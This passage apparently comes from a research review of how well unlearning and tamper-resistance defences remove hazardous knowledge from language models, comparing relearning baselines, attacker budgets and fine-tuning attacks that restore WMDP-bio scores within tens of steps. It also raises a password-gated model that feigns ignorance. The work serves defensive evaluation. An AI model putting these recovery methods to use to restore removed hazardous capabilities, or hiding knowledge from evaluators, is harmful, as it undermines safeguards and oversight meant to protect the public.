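The never-exposed baseline better fits the ordinary meaning of "removed". If a developer removes medical knowledge from a chatbot, the natural goal is the chatbot that training without medical texts would have produced. This baseline is also attainable, at least in small models, because perfect data filtering meets it by definition.

Comparing how fast a model relearns a capability with how fast a never-exposed model learns it can reveal remnants that a test of the outputs would miss. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained a small model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a never-exposed model on the English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its outputs were almost indistinguishable from those of the English-only model, on Korean text as well as English. When they taught Korean to both,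 the bilingual model learned it much faster. A third model, trained from random weights to copy the English-only model's outputs, learned Korean about as fast as the English-only model. The bilingual model's advantage must therefore come from what was left in its weights.

A pass is harder to interpret. A model may relearn slowly because the knowledge is gone, or because the removal method left the knowledge in place but made learning harder. Either could explain BERT-tiny's 252 steps. The result can also depend on the data. *UNO* (2025) compares unlearned image generators, after 50 attack steps, with generators retrained without the forgotten images. Every unlearned model produced the forgotten class less often than the retrained one when the data was handwritten digits, but more often when it was photographs of celebrities.

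The baseline also depends on what else the never-exposed model is trained on. Rathi and Radford filtered out medicine but deliberately kept biology. If they had filtered out biology too, the model would presumably have learned medicine more slowly, and the baseline would have been higher. The total amount of training matters as well. In their Korean experiment, Lee and colleagues gave the never-exposed model half as much text as the bilingual one. In their experiment with multiplication and division, they replaced the missing problems with other English text. Both choices are reasonable, but they produce different baselines.

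Training a second model from scratch for comparison is also expensive. *UNO* has no relearning comparison for ImageNet, a large image collection, because training another generator from scratch cost too much. The developer of a large language model would have to pay for a second pretraining run. The developer could afford a smaller pair of models, but would then have to assume that the result also holds for the large one.

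The most serious problem is that the baseline may be too low to protect anyone. A chatbot that meets it exactly is only as safe as one never trained on medicine. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model needed only 0.10 million tokens to catch up. For a hazardous subject that overlaps with ordinary science, a developer could truthfully claim complete removal and still release a model that an attacker can retrain in an afternoon.

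### Best alternative

An attacker doesn't care where the capability comes from. Suppose a rival company has released a chatbot that knows medicine, and that stripping its refusals takes 5 GPU-hours. In the earlier example, restoring medicine to the modified chatbot took 40 GPU-hours and learning it from random weights took 1,000. A sensible attacker would use the rival's chatbot, so releasing the modified one adds no danger, even though it fails the random-start baseline by a wide margin. Henderson and colleagues noted in 2023, when discussing restricted access, that attackers can turn to an equally capable model if one is openly available. Someone deciding whether to release a model needs this comparison with available models more than the other two.

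As a definition of removal, though, it has absurd results. The original chatbot, which has medical knowledge but refuses to discuss medicine, also takes 5 GPU-hours to restore, so it meets the baseline even though its developer has removed nothing. If the rival had never released its model, the chatbot would fail with the same weights.

The baseline can also only fall over time, unless a tester overlooked a cheap route or an existing one closes, because copies of released weights stay in circulation. A model that fails in January can pass in June because somebody else has released a less safe one. Each new release then becomes the alternative that the next developer compares its own model with. Two companies could each defend an unsafe release by pointing to the other's, and each would be right about the marginal effect of its own release.

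The baselines therefore suit different claims. A developer has to compare the model with a never-exposed one to show that a removal method leaves nothing useful behind, and with the alternatives available on the release date to show that releasing the model adds no danger. The random-start baseline shows the most protection conceivable. Readers can't tell from the word "removed" alone which of these comparisons, if any, someone has made.

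### Ratios between small costs

Whatever the baseline, a ratio of two costs doesn't show how large either one is. Glarou and Jaggi's method, DETER, goes beyond filtering by periodically training the model during pretraining to assign lower probability to medical text. Their largest DETER model needed more than 20 times as much medical text as the filtered model to reach the unfiltered model's loss, which by the never-exposed standard is better than complete removal.

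The DETER model needed 2.09 million tokens, perhaps twenty novels' worth of text, and the filtered model needed 0.10 million, or about one novel. One rented GPU would take about two minutes for the DETER model and six seconds for the filtered one, assuming six FLOP per weight per token and the speed of the fine-tuning run by O'Brien and colleagues described earlier. At 2 dollars per GPU-hour, the defence raises the attacker's computing bill from about a third of a cent to 7 cents. Glarou and Jaggi call these budgets small and give the larger one as 0.010% of the pretraining tokens. The absolute figures would presumably be higher for a bigger model with a more demanding threshold, but the ratio of 20 can't be used to estimate how much higher.

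The BERT-tiny experiment has the same limitation. Rosati and colleagues ran it on a MacBook, so even a scrubbed model that met the random-start baseline would have delayed an attacker only as long as a laptop takes to train a very small model. Lee and colleagues express robustness on a scale where 0 is ordinary unlearning and 1 is data filtering. A score of 1 means only that the model is as hard to retrain as a filtered one, and a filtered model may be easy to retrain.

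Some ratios don't describe an attack. Rathi and Radford's 7,000-fold slowdown means that an unfiltered model needs only about 1/7,000 of the full training compute to do as badly on medicine as their filtered model, which shows how little medicine the filtered model had learned. When they fine-tuned a filtered model on medical papers, it needed 13 times as many tokens as a model treated with RMU to catch up with the unfiltered one. Both figures are correct, but only the second is about restoring the capability, and readers also need the absolute number of tokens to judge whether 13 times is a lot.

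An absolute cost is not enough by itself either, because it doesn't show how much work the release saved the attacker. Computing prices also change, while the ratio of two costs measured on the same hardware stays roughly the same. For the DETER model, a reader needs to know that restoring the medical capability took 2.09 million tokens and about two minutes of computing, that this was 20 times as much as for a filtered model, and that the unfiltered model had been trained on about 10,000 times as much text to reach the same loss from random weights.

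## Which attackers do these budgets describe?

Restoring medicine to the DETER model took 2.09 million tokens for an attacker with the full weights, a large supply of medical papers and the best training settings. An attacker with other data or less access would need a different amount. Any claim about how hard a capability is to restore therefore depends on an attacker budget, which covers the attacker's data, computing resources and access to the model.

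### Data

Testers often assume that an attacker who wants to restore medicine to the chatbot has every medical text the developer removed, because the testers have those texts themselves. But if the chatbot scores well after training on them, either old knowledge has resurfaced or the chatbot has just learned the answers. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned O'Brien and colleagues' strictly filtered model on part of WMDP-bio. After 293 steps, it scored 58.5% on the questions it had trained on and 45.3% on questions it had not seen. Memorised answers probably explain most of the gap. An attacker who already has all the facts also needs the model less, though they may still want help applying them.

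For a subject like medicine, it is more realistic to assume that the attacker has related public text. The attacker in Glarou and Jaggi's experiments uses papers from PubMed, a public archive of medical research. But such text may not teach exactly what the attacker wants. Glarou and Jaggi kept training their largest DETER model until it had seen about eight times as much PubMed text as it needed to reach the recovery threshold. The model still gave the correct answers to medical exam questions a lower probability than the filtered model did after the same training.

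An attacker can get text that has nothing to do with the removed subject for almost nothing. If the chatbot regains its medical knowledge after training on cookery recipes, the knowledge must have been in the weights all along. This can also happen by accident. In *TamperBench*, fine-tuning on harmless data made models more willing to answer harmful requests and barely reduced their general ability. Those models had only learned to refuse, so the result shows how fragile refusal is, but not whether removed knowledge would come back in the same way.

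An attacker without suitable texts could use another model to write some. For example, a chatbot with medical knowledge could produce thousands of practice questions with answers, so how hard the data is to get depends partly on which other models are available.

Some attacks need no data. *FIT to Forget* (2026) describes one that stores the weights at much lower precision. Unlearning often changes each weight only slightly, so coarse rounding can turn the old and new values into the same number and cancel the unlearning. This attacker needs the full weights but no medical text or training steps, so a budget stated only in tokens or steps would miss the attack.

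### Testing on facts the attacker doesn't have

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that separates recovery from new teaching. They start from a strict definition of removal. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. The correct answer is 1948. An unlearning method has removed this information if the resulting weights would have been no different, apart from the randomness of training, had the answer been 1949. In symbols,

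$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the weights before unlearning, $U$ the unlearning method, and $Y$ the correct answer, treated as unknown. The mutual information $I$ measures how much the unlearned weights reveal about the answer.

Nobody can calculate this quantity directly for billions of weights, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They collect independent facts, apply unlearning to all of them, and randomly divide them into two sets, $T$ and $V$. The attacker fine-tunes the model on $T$ and then tests it on $V$. For example, $T$ might include the release of Pac-Man in 1980, and $V$ the year Juan Carlos I became King of Spain. Knowing the first date doesn't help predict the second, so if the model's score on $V$ rises, fine-tuning must have recovered information that was already in its weights.

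An attacker who trains the model on $T$ can also restore the facts in $V$ if unlearning only taught the model a general tendency not to answer questions of a certain kind, because the training removes that tendency. This test also saves the tester from training a second model for the never-exposed baseline. A model that never encountered the facts can only guess, so it should score about 25% with four answer options.

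Deeb and Roger used four datasets. The first lists major events of the twentieth century and their years. The second has questions from MMLU, sorted by subject into ten groups with little in common. The third has the 785 of WMDP's 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions that were left after they removed near-duplicates and questions that test a skill. The fourth gives random years of birth for invented people, and the model first had to learn these through fine-tuning. For each dataset, $T$ had 628 questions and $V$ had 157.

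Deeb and Roger ran most of the tests on the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, with three unlearning methods: RMU, gradient difference, and training on wrong answers. Gradient difference trains the model to assign lower probability to the unwanted text while training it normally on other text. They applied the methods to plain sentences and ran the attack with multiple-choice questions, since unlearning should remove a fact and not just one way of phrasing it. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on the knowledge to be kept fell by no more than 5%.

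The attacker tried six learning rates, going through $T$ six times at each, and kept the best score on $V$. Deeb and Roger then calculated

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after the attack}}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after the same training}}$$

For the three datasets of facts that the model had learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every unlearning method. If the original model scored 80%, for instance, the attack would bring the unlearned model back to at least 70%, whereas guessing alone would give a recovery rate of 31%. The methods had therefore hidden most of the information instead of removing it. Stronger unlearning didn't help much, because the attack still recovered most of the historical dates when Deeb and Roger applied RMU to them so heavily that accuracy on other knowledge fell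 to 25%.

Choosing the best score on $V$ slightly favours the attacker. But a model that had never learned the invented birthdays reached only 31.2% under the same procedure, so neither this choice nor any connection between the facts can explain recovery as large as that found with the other datasets.

On the invented birthdays, the recovery rate was again high for RMU but fell below 35% for the other two methods, not far from what guessing would produce. The first version of the paper had reported successful recovery here too. After a reviewer's question, Deeb and Roger found that some names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and removing the duplicates changed the result. They suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pretraining, which makes those facts easier to erase. If so, researchers who test unlearning on facts they have just taught a model may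 overestimate how well it works on knowledge from pretraining. However, only one dataset supports this.

### What the test can miss

A failed recovery is less conclusive than a successful one. An unlearning method might hide each fact in a different part of the network, and training on $T$ would then fail to recover $V$. To gauge this problem, Deeb and Roger built a model that certainly contained hidden facts. They taught it birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then suppressed some of those birthdays by changing only the second half. They also trained it to keep answering questions about other people's birthdays, so that it couldn't refuse the whole topic. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays was 35% after unlearning and 83% after the attack. The test can therefore detect some selective hiding, though a developer might find a more thorough way to hide facts.

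One reader objected that the test could also fail a method that had worked. If someone removed every fact about Harry Potter from a model, its remaining knowledge might still imply the missing facts, and a little fine-tuning could restore them. The authors replied that such a model would be no safer, since an attacker could recover the facts just as easily. They gave the example of a model in which every fact had become its opposite, where an attacker who noticed the pattern would only have to reverse the answers. This reply is convincing for a developer worried about misuse. It also shows that the test depends on the facts being independent, because a model that can work out $V$ from its other knowledge is not just guessing.

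Another reader suggested that the invented birthdays were easy to erase because they were random and unconnected, not because the model had learned them through fine-tuning. The authors agreed this was plausible but pointed out that the exact years of historical events are also fairly isolated facts, and the attack recovered those about as well as the others.

The authors raised a more worrying possibility. If someone found a way to make models resist fine-tuning, a developer could train a model to appear ignorant of a subject unless the prompt contained a password. The attack would then fail to recover the knowledge, even though the model still had it. The authors thought there was no hope of making models resist fine-tuning well against an attacker with full access and decent resources, and the test depends on this being true.

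The test also doesn't measure recovery cost. It shows whether someone who has part of the removed material can get the rest from the model, but a capability such as writing code doesn't divide into independent facts. For medicine, it could show whether the chatbot can still give particular doses, but not how long it would take to learn to diagnose illness.

### Compute

Attack budgets in this literature are often only a few hundred steps. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) give 500 steps as an example of a reasonable limit in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Their defence, TAR, trains a model against simulated attacks, as MLAC does. Li, Wang and colleagues attack models with 150 steps of 16 examples each in their WMDP experiments.

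These numbers mean little unless we also know how the attacker chose the learning rate. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an RMU-treated version of Llama 3.1 with five different learning rates, aiming for 60% on WMDP-bio. At the lowest rate, the model had not reached 60% after 510 steps, and at the highest it took 23. The total for all five rates was about 636 steps. A paper could report that the same attack took 23 steps, more than 510, or about 636.

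Researchers handle this search differently. Glarou and Jaggi let the attacker use the best learning rate and schedule, and count only that run's tokens. *TamperBench* allows 40 runs per search and reports the most harmful result, along with an average over all the malicious attacks as a rough sign of how much searching an attacker might need. In their experiments with invented authors, Li, Wang and colleagues choose the learning rate once on the undefended model and use it against every defence. This treats the defences equally, but a real attacker would adjust the rate to the model they had downloaded. A defence that only changed which rate works best could therefore look much stronger than it is.

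Deeb and Roger found that an attack's success can depend on how thoroughly the attacker searches for fine-tuning settings. They tested RepNoise, a defence that adds noise to a model's representations of harmful text to make fine-tuning less effective. After trying many learning rates and training lengths, they recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model.

### Access

Someone who can only send prompts to the chatbot has the weakest form of access. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* argues that a developer should choose an unlearning method based on the access attackers will have. Behavioural suppression may be enough against ordinary users, but the survey calls for true forgetting when attackers may obtain the model itself and the main concern is hazardous knowledge.

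Tamirisa and colleagues exclude attacks that use only prompts, because they study changes to the weights. This is reasonable for an experiment on fine-tuning, but it leaves a claim about an open-weight model incomplete. Anyone who has the weights can also write prompts, so a model could withstand 500 steps of training and still reveal its knowledge in response to a clever prompt.

A fine-tuning service gives attackers more access than prompting does, but less than having the full weights. The customer uploads examples, and the company trains the model on its own computers. The company can reject suspicious examples or limit the training, though attackers may hide a few harmful examples among many harmless ones. *TamperBench* includes a weakened attack like this, limited to 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. After this attack, the open-weight model Qwen3-8B had a harmfulness score of 0.56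 on a scale from 0 to 1, which one defence with carefully chosen settings reduced to 0.07. Under the full attack, no defence in the same comparison kept any model's score below 0.82. A defence that is adequate for a fine-tuning service may therefore give almost no protection to an open-weight release.

Attackers also differ in how much they know about the defence. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* calls for tests against attackers who know which unlearning procedure the developer used. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues distinguish a "safety regime", which aims to prevent accidental misuse, from a "security regime" with motivated attackers of varying skill and budget. Their defence, SpecDef, rearranges the weights so that ordinary fine-tuning breaks the model, but they acknowledge that an attacker who understands the rearrangement can undo it. An attacker with this knowledge can therefore succeed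 with an amount of data and compute that would otherwise be insufficient. A developer who publishes the method along with the model should assume that attackers have read about it.

### The attacked model must still work

An attack may restore a harmful behaviour while damaging the model's general ability. In *TamperBench*, the harmfulness score measures how specifically and convincingly a model responds to dangerous requests. When the attacker maximised only this score, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell from 59% to 18%. The model scored as harmful but had probably lost much of the competence that would make its answers useful to a criminal. Without a check on general ability, the score exaggerates the attack's success and makes the recovery cost look too low.

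*TamperBench* therefore counts an attack only if it lowers MMLU-Pro accuracy by no more than 10% relative to the model before the attack. Li, Wang and colleagues set the limit at 90% of a reference level of general ability. A tester can add the condition to the formal definition by Rosati and colleagues by counting only attacks that reduce usefulness by no more than a fixed amount.

The condition matters most for tests of refusal, because a broken chatbot can still agree to every request. Damage already tends to lower a knowledge score, since a broken chatbot can't answer difficult medical questions correctly. The condition still matters for knowledge tests, because a model could learn to answer multiple-choice questions about medicine and lose the ability to explain a diagnosis in a paragraph.

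Requiring an attack to preserve too much of the chatbot's general ability makes the recovery cost look too high, because the attacker can keep an untouched copy for everything except medicine. *TamperBench* accepts that a successful attack may not always have to preserve general ability. A more sensible condition would require only the abilities that the harmful task needs, such as following instructions and reasoning about biology.

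The effect of a limit on accuracy loss also depends on which model it is measured against. *TamperBench* found that TAR reduced the MMLU-Pro accuracy of one Llama model from about 45% to 18% before any attack. A limit of 10% below that level is a very low standard for the attacked model. Setting the limit relative to the original model would avoid this problem, but the attacker would then have to repair damage that the defence had caused, and the defence would appear stronger because it had damaged the model.

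Rosati, Zeng and colleagues count the collapse of a model during fine-tuning as a success for the defence. They record a collapse when the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, more than doubles. But an attacker whose copy collapses can reload the original file and try again with a lower learning rate, so collapse is evidence of a high recovery cost only if it happens across a wide range of settings.

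### The budgets compared

All the attackers in this table have the full weights. The last column lists attackers the researchers excluded or did not test, and costs they did not count.

| Source | Attacker's data | Attacker's compute | Excluded, untested or not counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henderson and colleagues | Small sets of labeled biographies | Up to 1,000 steps, 50 trials | Attackers with plenty of data |
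| Tamirisa and colleagues | Varies, including datasets not used to build the defence | For example 500 steps; up to 26 different attacks | Prompt-only attacks; spending a significant fraction of the pretraining compute |
| Deeb and Roger | 628 of the removed facts | Six passes at each of six learning rates | Skills; attackers who already have the facts in the exam |
| *TamperBench* | Harmful examples or harmless text | 40 runs per attack and model | Attacks that cost over 10% of general ability; removal of knowledge |
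| Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (February 2026) | WMDP-bio material | About 500 steps at each of five learning rates | Attackers who can afford to train from scratch or distil the model |
| Li, Wang and colleagues | The forbidden material | 150 steps, or ten passes through the data | A separate search for the best learning rate against each defence |
| Rosati and colleagues (October 2026) | Part of WMDP-bio | 293 steps | The cost of preparing the weights before training |
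| Glarou and Jaggi | PubMed papers | As many tokens as the threshold requires | Failed runs |

The budgets differ too much to rank the defences by their reported numbers. A model that withstands 500 training steps with little data may be easier to retrain than one that regains the capability after 300 steps with the removed material itself.

Tamirisa and colleagues exclude attackers willing to spend a significant fraction of the pretraining compute, because they could train their own model without safeguards. This fits the random-start baseline. The exclusion of distillation is harder to justify. Distillation trains another model to copy the original's outputs, which could transfer the chatbot's general abilities to a network whose weights don't resist medical training. Unlike an attacker who trains from scratch, this one benefits from the release, and may need much less compute than a full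 pretraining run. A recovery cost that leaves out distillation could therefore be too high.

The attackers that researchers exclude also have far larger budgets than those they test. 500 steps take roughly 1/35,000 of the original training compute, going by the proportions of O'Brien and colleagues' long fine-tuning run. If "a significant fraction" means 1%, an attacker could train for 350 times as long and still be someone Tamirisa and colleagues intend to stop. An experiment that ends after 500 steps provides no direct evidence about this attacker, and a claim that restoring the capability takes about as much compute as learning it from scratch would have to hold for even larger budgets.

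## How much fine-tuning do removals made after training withstand?

Developers who have already pretrained a model would usually rather modify it than train another one without the unwanted material. Researchers who attack the modified models often restore the capability within a few dozen steps of fine-tuning, sometimes without using any hazardous text. Some methods from 2026 do much better in their developers' own tests, but those tests leave important questions unanswered.

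### TAR and its 26 attacks

Tamirisa and colleagues were the first to report strong resistance to fine-tuning in a modern language model, using a defence called TAR. They first scrambled the model's representations of hazardous text, much as RMU does, but with a different random direction for each token. They then trained the model for 750 steps against simulated attacks of 64 fine-tuning steps each.

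MLAC, the older defence that rehearses attacks, tries to keep the attacker's loss high. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried a similar objective, the model learned to raise the loss only in the first few steps of an attack, after which it stayed low. They switched to making the attacked model as uncertain as possible about hazardous text, which they measured by the entropy

$$H = -\sum_{v} p(v)\,\log p(v)$$

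Here $p(v)$ is the probability that the attacked model assigns to $v$ as the next token. Entropy is highest when all tokens are equally probable, and this maximum is about 11.76 for Llama 3's 128,256 tokens. With this objective, the simulated attacker eventually made no progress at any of the 64 steps.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested the biology version of TAR with 26 attacks of 500 steps each. The attacks differed in training text, learning rate, batch size and optimiser (the rule that turns the loss into weight changes). The table gives accuracy in percent for a Llama 3 model with eight billion weights. "General knowledge" covers the MMLU subjects unrelated to the removed one.

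| Model | General knowledge before the attacks | WMDP-bio before | WMDP-bio after, average of all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| RMU | 65.8 | 31.2 | 64.9 |
| TAR | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |

The attacks undid nearly all of RMU's effect and little of TAR's, but TAR also lowered the model's general knowledge score by 12.6 points. In the attacks where TAR kept the WMDP score low, the model's general ability afterward was low too. Tamirisa and colleagues consider this the attacker's problem, but they acknowledge that an honest user whose data happened to include some forbidden material would also end up with a poor model. Fine-tuning the TAR model on economics texts did not cause this problem. It raised the model's economics score by five points and its WMDP-bio score by only two.

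The average in the last column is a poor guide to what an attacker could achieve, because an attacker needs only one attack that works. If 20 of the 26 attacks had left the model at 26% and the other six had brought it to 66% (invented numbers), the average would still be 35.2%. Some of the 26 attacks worked better than others. Tamirisa and colleagues report that TAR was less reliable against parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights instead of all the existing ones.

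TAR's resistance also depended heavily on which attacks the researchers thought to rehearse in training. A two-stage attack that an earlier version had never rehearsed brought that version's WMDP-bio score to 58.7%. After the researchers added a 64-step version of the attack to the training, the 500-step version reached only 29.7%. A developer can therefore repair a known weakness by rehearsing the attack that exploits it.

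### Repeating the attacks

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) retested TAR and RepNoise, mostly with the kinds of attack that the developers claimed their methods withstood. Tamirisa and colleagues claimed at the time that TAR could resist up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues ran three of the original 1,000-step attacks on TAR five times each, with different random seeds. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third reached about 45% on WMDP-bio. In the new runs, the best of five attempts exceeded 60% for all three attacks, close to the undefended model's score.

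The developers of TAR then found that their software had ignored the seeds they chose, so their test attacks presented examples only in orders already used to train the defence. After fixing this, they confirmed that the result of a 1,000-step attack varies with the order of the examples. The attacker's loss still stayed high for the first 500 steps in all five of their repeats. Attacks in their revised paper last 500 steps by default, so the claimed resistance fell by a factor of ten with no change in the method.

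Qi and colleagues also found that attacks on both defences became more consistent when they replaced the developers' fine-tuning software with a widely used package. They found that TAR's resistance came from unusually large weight changes in the first few steps, which seemed to break the model. With a learning-rate schedule that avoided this, every run largely restored the WMDP-bio score. TAR seems to have made fine-tuning unstable rather than removing knowledge of biology.

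One removal failed without any fine-tuning. The first public version of TAR scored at chance on WMDP-bio when the tester compared the probabilities of the letters A to D. It scored above 45% when Qi and colleagues asked the same questions in the model's normal chat format and had people or GPT-4o read its full replies. The developers attributed the failure to hazardous material accidentally included in the data meant to preserve general ability. They cleaned the data and retrained, and the weakness disappeared, but the new version was overly cautious about harmless biology questions.

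The strongest evidence against claims of removal comes from training on harmless text. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the TAR model only on the text that its developers had used to preserve its other knowledge, and its WMDP-bio score largely recovered. This text came from a collection selected for its relevance to biology, so it may have taught the model a little, but probably not enough to explain the recovery. RepNoise largely failed after training on 100 harmless examples. An attacker needs no hazardous data to restore the capability in such a model, so by the data criterion the capability was never removed.

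### Nine defences at five learning rates

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues tested ten defences in the experiment where an RMU-treated model took 23 steps to reach 60% on WMDP-bio. One was data filtering, which withstood fine-tuning longer than the rest. The other nine modify a finished model, here the eight-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1. The table shows six of these nine next to the unprotected model. ELM is another unlearning method, and NPO-SAM is meant to find weights that would still count as unlearned after small changes.

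| Model | WMDP-bio before the attack | Steps to 60%, lowest learning rate | Steps to 60%, highest learning rate | Fewest steps at any of the five rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 48.2% | 93 | 10 | 10 |
| ELM | 20.4% | 120 | 20 | 20 |
| RMU | 25.9% | not reached in 510 | 23 | 23 |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | not reached in 510 | 33 | 30 |
| NPO-SAM | 27.5% | not reached in 510 | 63 | 43 |
| Gradient difference | 22.7% | not reached in 510 | 50 | 50 |
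| TAR | 29.0% | not reached in 510 | 66 | 66 |

A tester who used only the lowest learning rate would have reported that seven of the nine defences withstood 500 steps, but even the unprotected model learned slowly at that rate. At the highest rate, none of the nine lasted longer than 66 steps on average. If the attacker chooses the best rate for each model, TAR requires almost seven times as many steps as the unprotected model, and ELM only twice as many. These ratios are rough because the testers seem to have checked the score only every ten steps, so the unprotected model may have needed fewer than ten.

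The 60% threshold is also unusually high for this experiment, since the unprotected model started at only 48.2%. Every model had to do better on the exam than the original had, so the table probably overstates how much fine-tuning it takes to restore the original score. Comparing the results with those for the unprotected model partly corrects for this. Against the best of these defences, the attacker needed 56 more steps than with the unprotected model.

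Reversing any of the removals in the table takes far less compute than training from scratch. By the rough proportion used earlier for 500 steps, 66 steps take about 1/265,000 of the compute for a full training run. The fraction depends on the batch size and the model, but neither could plausibly close the gap.

The 66 steps for TAR also look hard to reconcile with the 500 that Tamirisa and colleagues report. The experiments used different versions of Llama and different training text for the attacker. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues used WMDP-bio material, which should raise the score on that exam quickly. Their learning rates were not extreme, however, since the highest lies between two that Tamirisa and colleagues used. The most likely explanation is that TAR's resistance depends heavily on what the attacker trains on. If so, the 500-step figure is meaningful only alongside a list of the attacker's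 datasets.

Che, Casper and colleagues had earlier found similarly low numbers. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), they reported undoing state-of-the-art unlearning within 16 steps of fine-tuning. They also found that a model's resistance to changes in its weights helps predict its resistance to new prompt-based attacks, so these tests are useful even for a model whose weights stay private.

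### What happens when the attacker keeps going

Qi and colleagues compare a well-defined claim of resistance to the rating of a safe. A TL-15 safe has withstood an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The revised claim for TAR is similarly limited to 26 listed attacks and 500 steps. But a time limit is useful for a safe because a burglar may have to leave before someone comes, whereas a person who has downloaded a model can keep fine-tuning it for as long as they like.

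In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of this extra time and classified fifteen defences by what each assumes about the attacker. Some protect the model against changes of limited size to its weights or representations. RepNoise scrambles the representations the model has at release. MLAC and TAR train the model against short simulated attacks. Others make the model work worse in general as it learns harmful behaviour. In every case, the developer builds in the protection before release, and nothing maintains it once the attacker starts changing the weights.

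The experiments covered six of these defences on four models with seven or eight billion weights. Each attack fine-tuned a model on 9,000 harmful requests with compliant answers, going through them three times in 3,375 steps. Running each combination of defence and model at three learning rates gave 72 runs. A separate model scored the answers from 0 to 1 for how useful they were to someone making the harmful request.

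In all 72 runs the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by 0.372 on average. With Llama 3.1 at the highest rate, the six defended models finished with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one with 0.528. In most runs the rise began during the first pass through the data, at about the same point as in the undefended model, so the extra training was often unnecessary.

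The smallest of the 72 increases was only 0.022, so "all 72" is a less demanding standard than it sounds. With VAA, a defence that trains against small weight changes and emphasises the safety examples a model handles worst, Zephyr's harmfulness never exceeded 0.069. But the protected Zephyr was already much weaker, with 42.5% accuracy on a set of general questions compared with 66.4% for the original. On Qwen3 with VAA, harmfulness rose to 0.363 before falling to 0.241, while general accuracy dropped from 45.5% to 25.5%. An attacker might have little use for that final model, but could save a copy from earlier in the run.

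These experiments measure a model's willingness to answer, not its knowledge, so they can't show how fast it relearns a removed subject. They also used one dataset and one seed per run, and Zloczower and colleagues acknowledge that even 3,375 steps is a limited amount of training.

Their lesson about budgets still applies to both kinds of defence. A developer has to finish the defence before release, while the attacker can inspect the released weights and then decide how long to train. Few real attackers can run 100 steps but not 1,000. If a developer tests up to 500 steps, the attacker can use 1,000, and the TAR results show how much can change between the two. Zloczower and colleagues cite an older recommendation, from research on attacks against image classifiers, to double the length of the attack and check that its success doesn't increase.

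### Newer defences

Several defences from 2026 were designed to address these failures. The results below come from their developers' own experiments, as the first results for TAR did.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation of why unlearning is so easy to reverse. A model's representations of a subject vary a lot along a few directions and only slightly along thousands of others. Ordinary unlearning mostly changes the representations along the few dominant directions, and fine-tuning often reverses more than 90% of that change. Xiao and colleagues derive an approximate formula for the share of the change along direction $k$ that an attack reverses:

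$$R_k \approx 1 - \exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T)$$

Here $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of the representations along that direction, $T$ is the number of attack steps, and $c$ is a positive constant. If an attacker reverses 90% of the change along a dominant direction in 10 steps, the same 10 steps would reverse only about 2% of the change along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. Reversing 90% of that change would take 1,000 steps.

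Their method, minor-component unlearning, therefore ignores the dominant directions when calculating what to change. They tested it with Deeb and Roger's procedure, which trains the model on some of the removed facts and tests it on the others. The table shows some of their results on WMDP-bio, where the original model scored 64.0%. MLP Breaking unlearns by pushing the outputs of certain layers away from their original direction. CIR, an earlier technique, filters the dominant directions out of each weight update.

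| Method | After unlearning | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| MLP Breaking | 29.9% | 58.8% |
| MLP Breaking with minor components | 29.1% | 57.5% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 22.1% | 29.7% |
| MLP Breaking with both | 22.8% | 26.4% |

The final score of 26.4% is close to guessing, and the model's MMLU score fell by less than one point. Older methods did far worse in Deeb and Roger's tests on facts from pretraining. Most of the improvement on this exam comes from CIR, but the new method contributes more on the cybersecurity exam, where adding it to CIR lowers the score after the attack from 37.2% to 31.6%.

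These scores call for caution because Deeb and Roger's procedure can miss knowledge if a method hides each fact separately. Xiao and colleagues say the minor directions hold information specific to single examples. A method that works along those directions could suppress each fact separately, so a low score might mean either that the facts are gone or that the attacker would have to recover them one at a time. A more informative test would train the model on text about the missing facts and compare how much training it needs with the never-exposed baseline. The formula also predicts delay, since $R_k$ approaches 1 as $T$ grows. Xiao and colleagues argue separately that the attacker's updates along minor directions cancel out even in a very long attack, but both arguments rely on a simplified, linear model of training.

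PATCHER, from *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), makes longer rehearsals affordable. TAR has to simulate a new attack for each of its own training steps. PATCHER runs one long attack, records the total change $\delta$ that it made to the weights, and reuses that change for many steps of defence training:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{def}} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(\theta + \delta) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(\theta)$$

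The loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}$ is low when the model gives safe answers. The first term therefore trains the model to stay safe after the recorded attack, the second trains it to be safe as released, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two.

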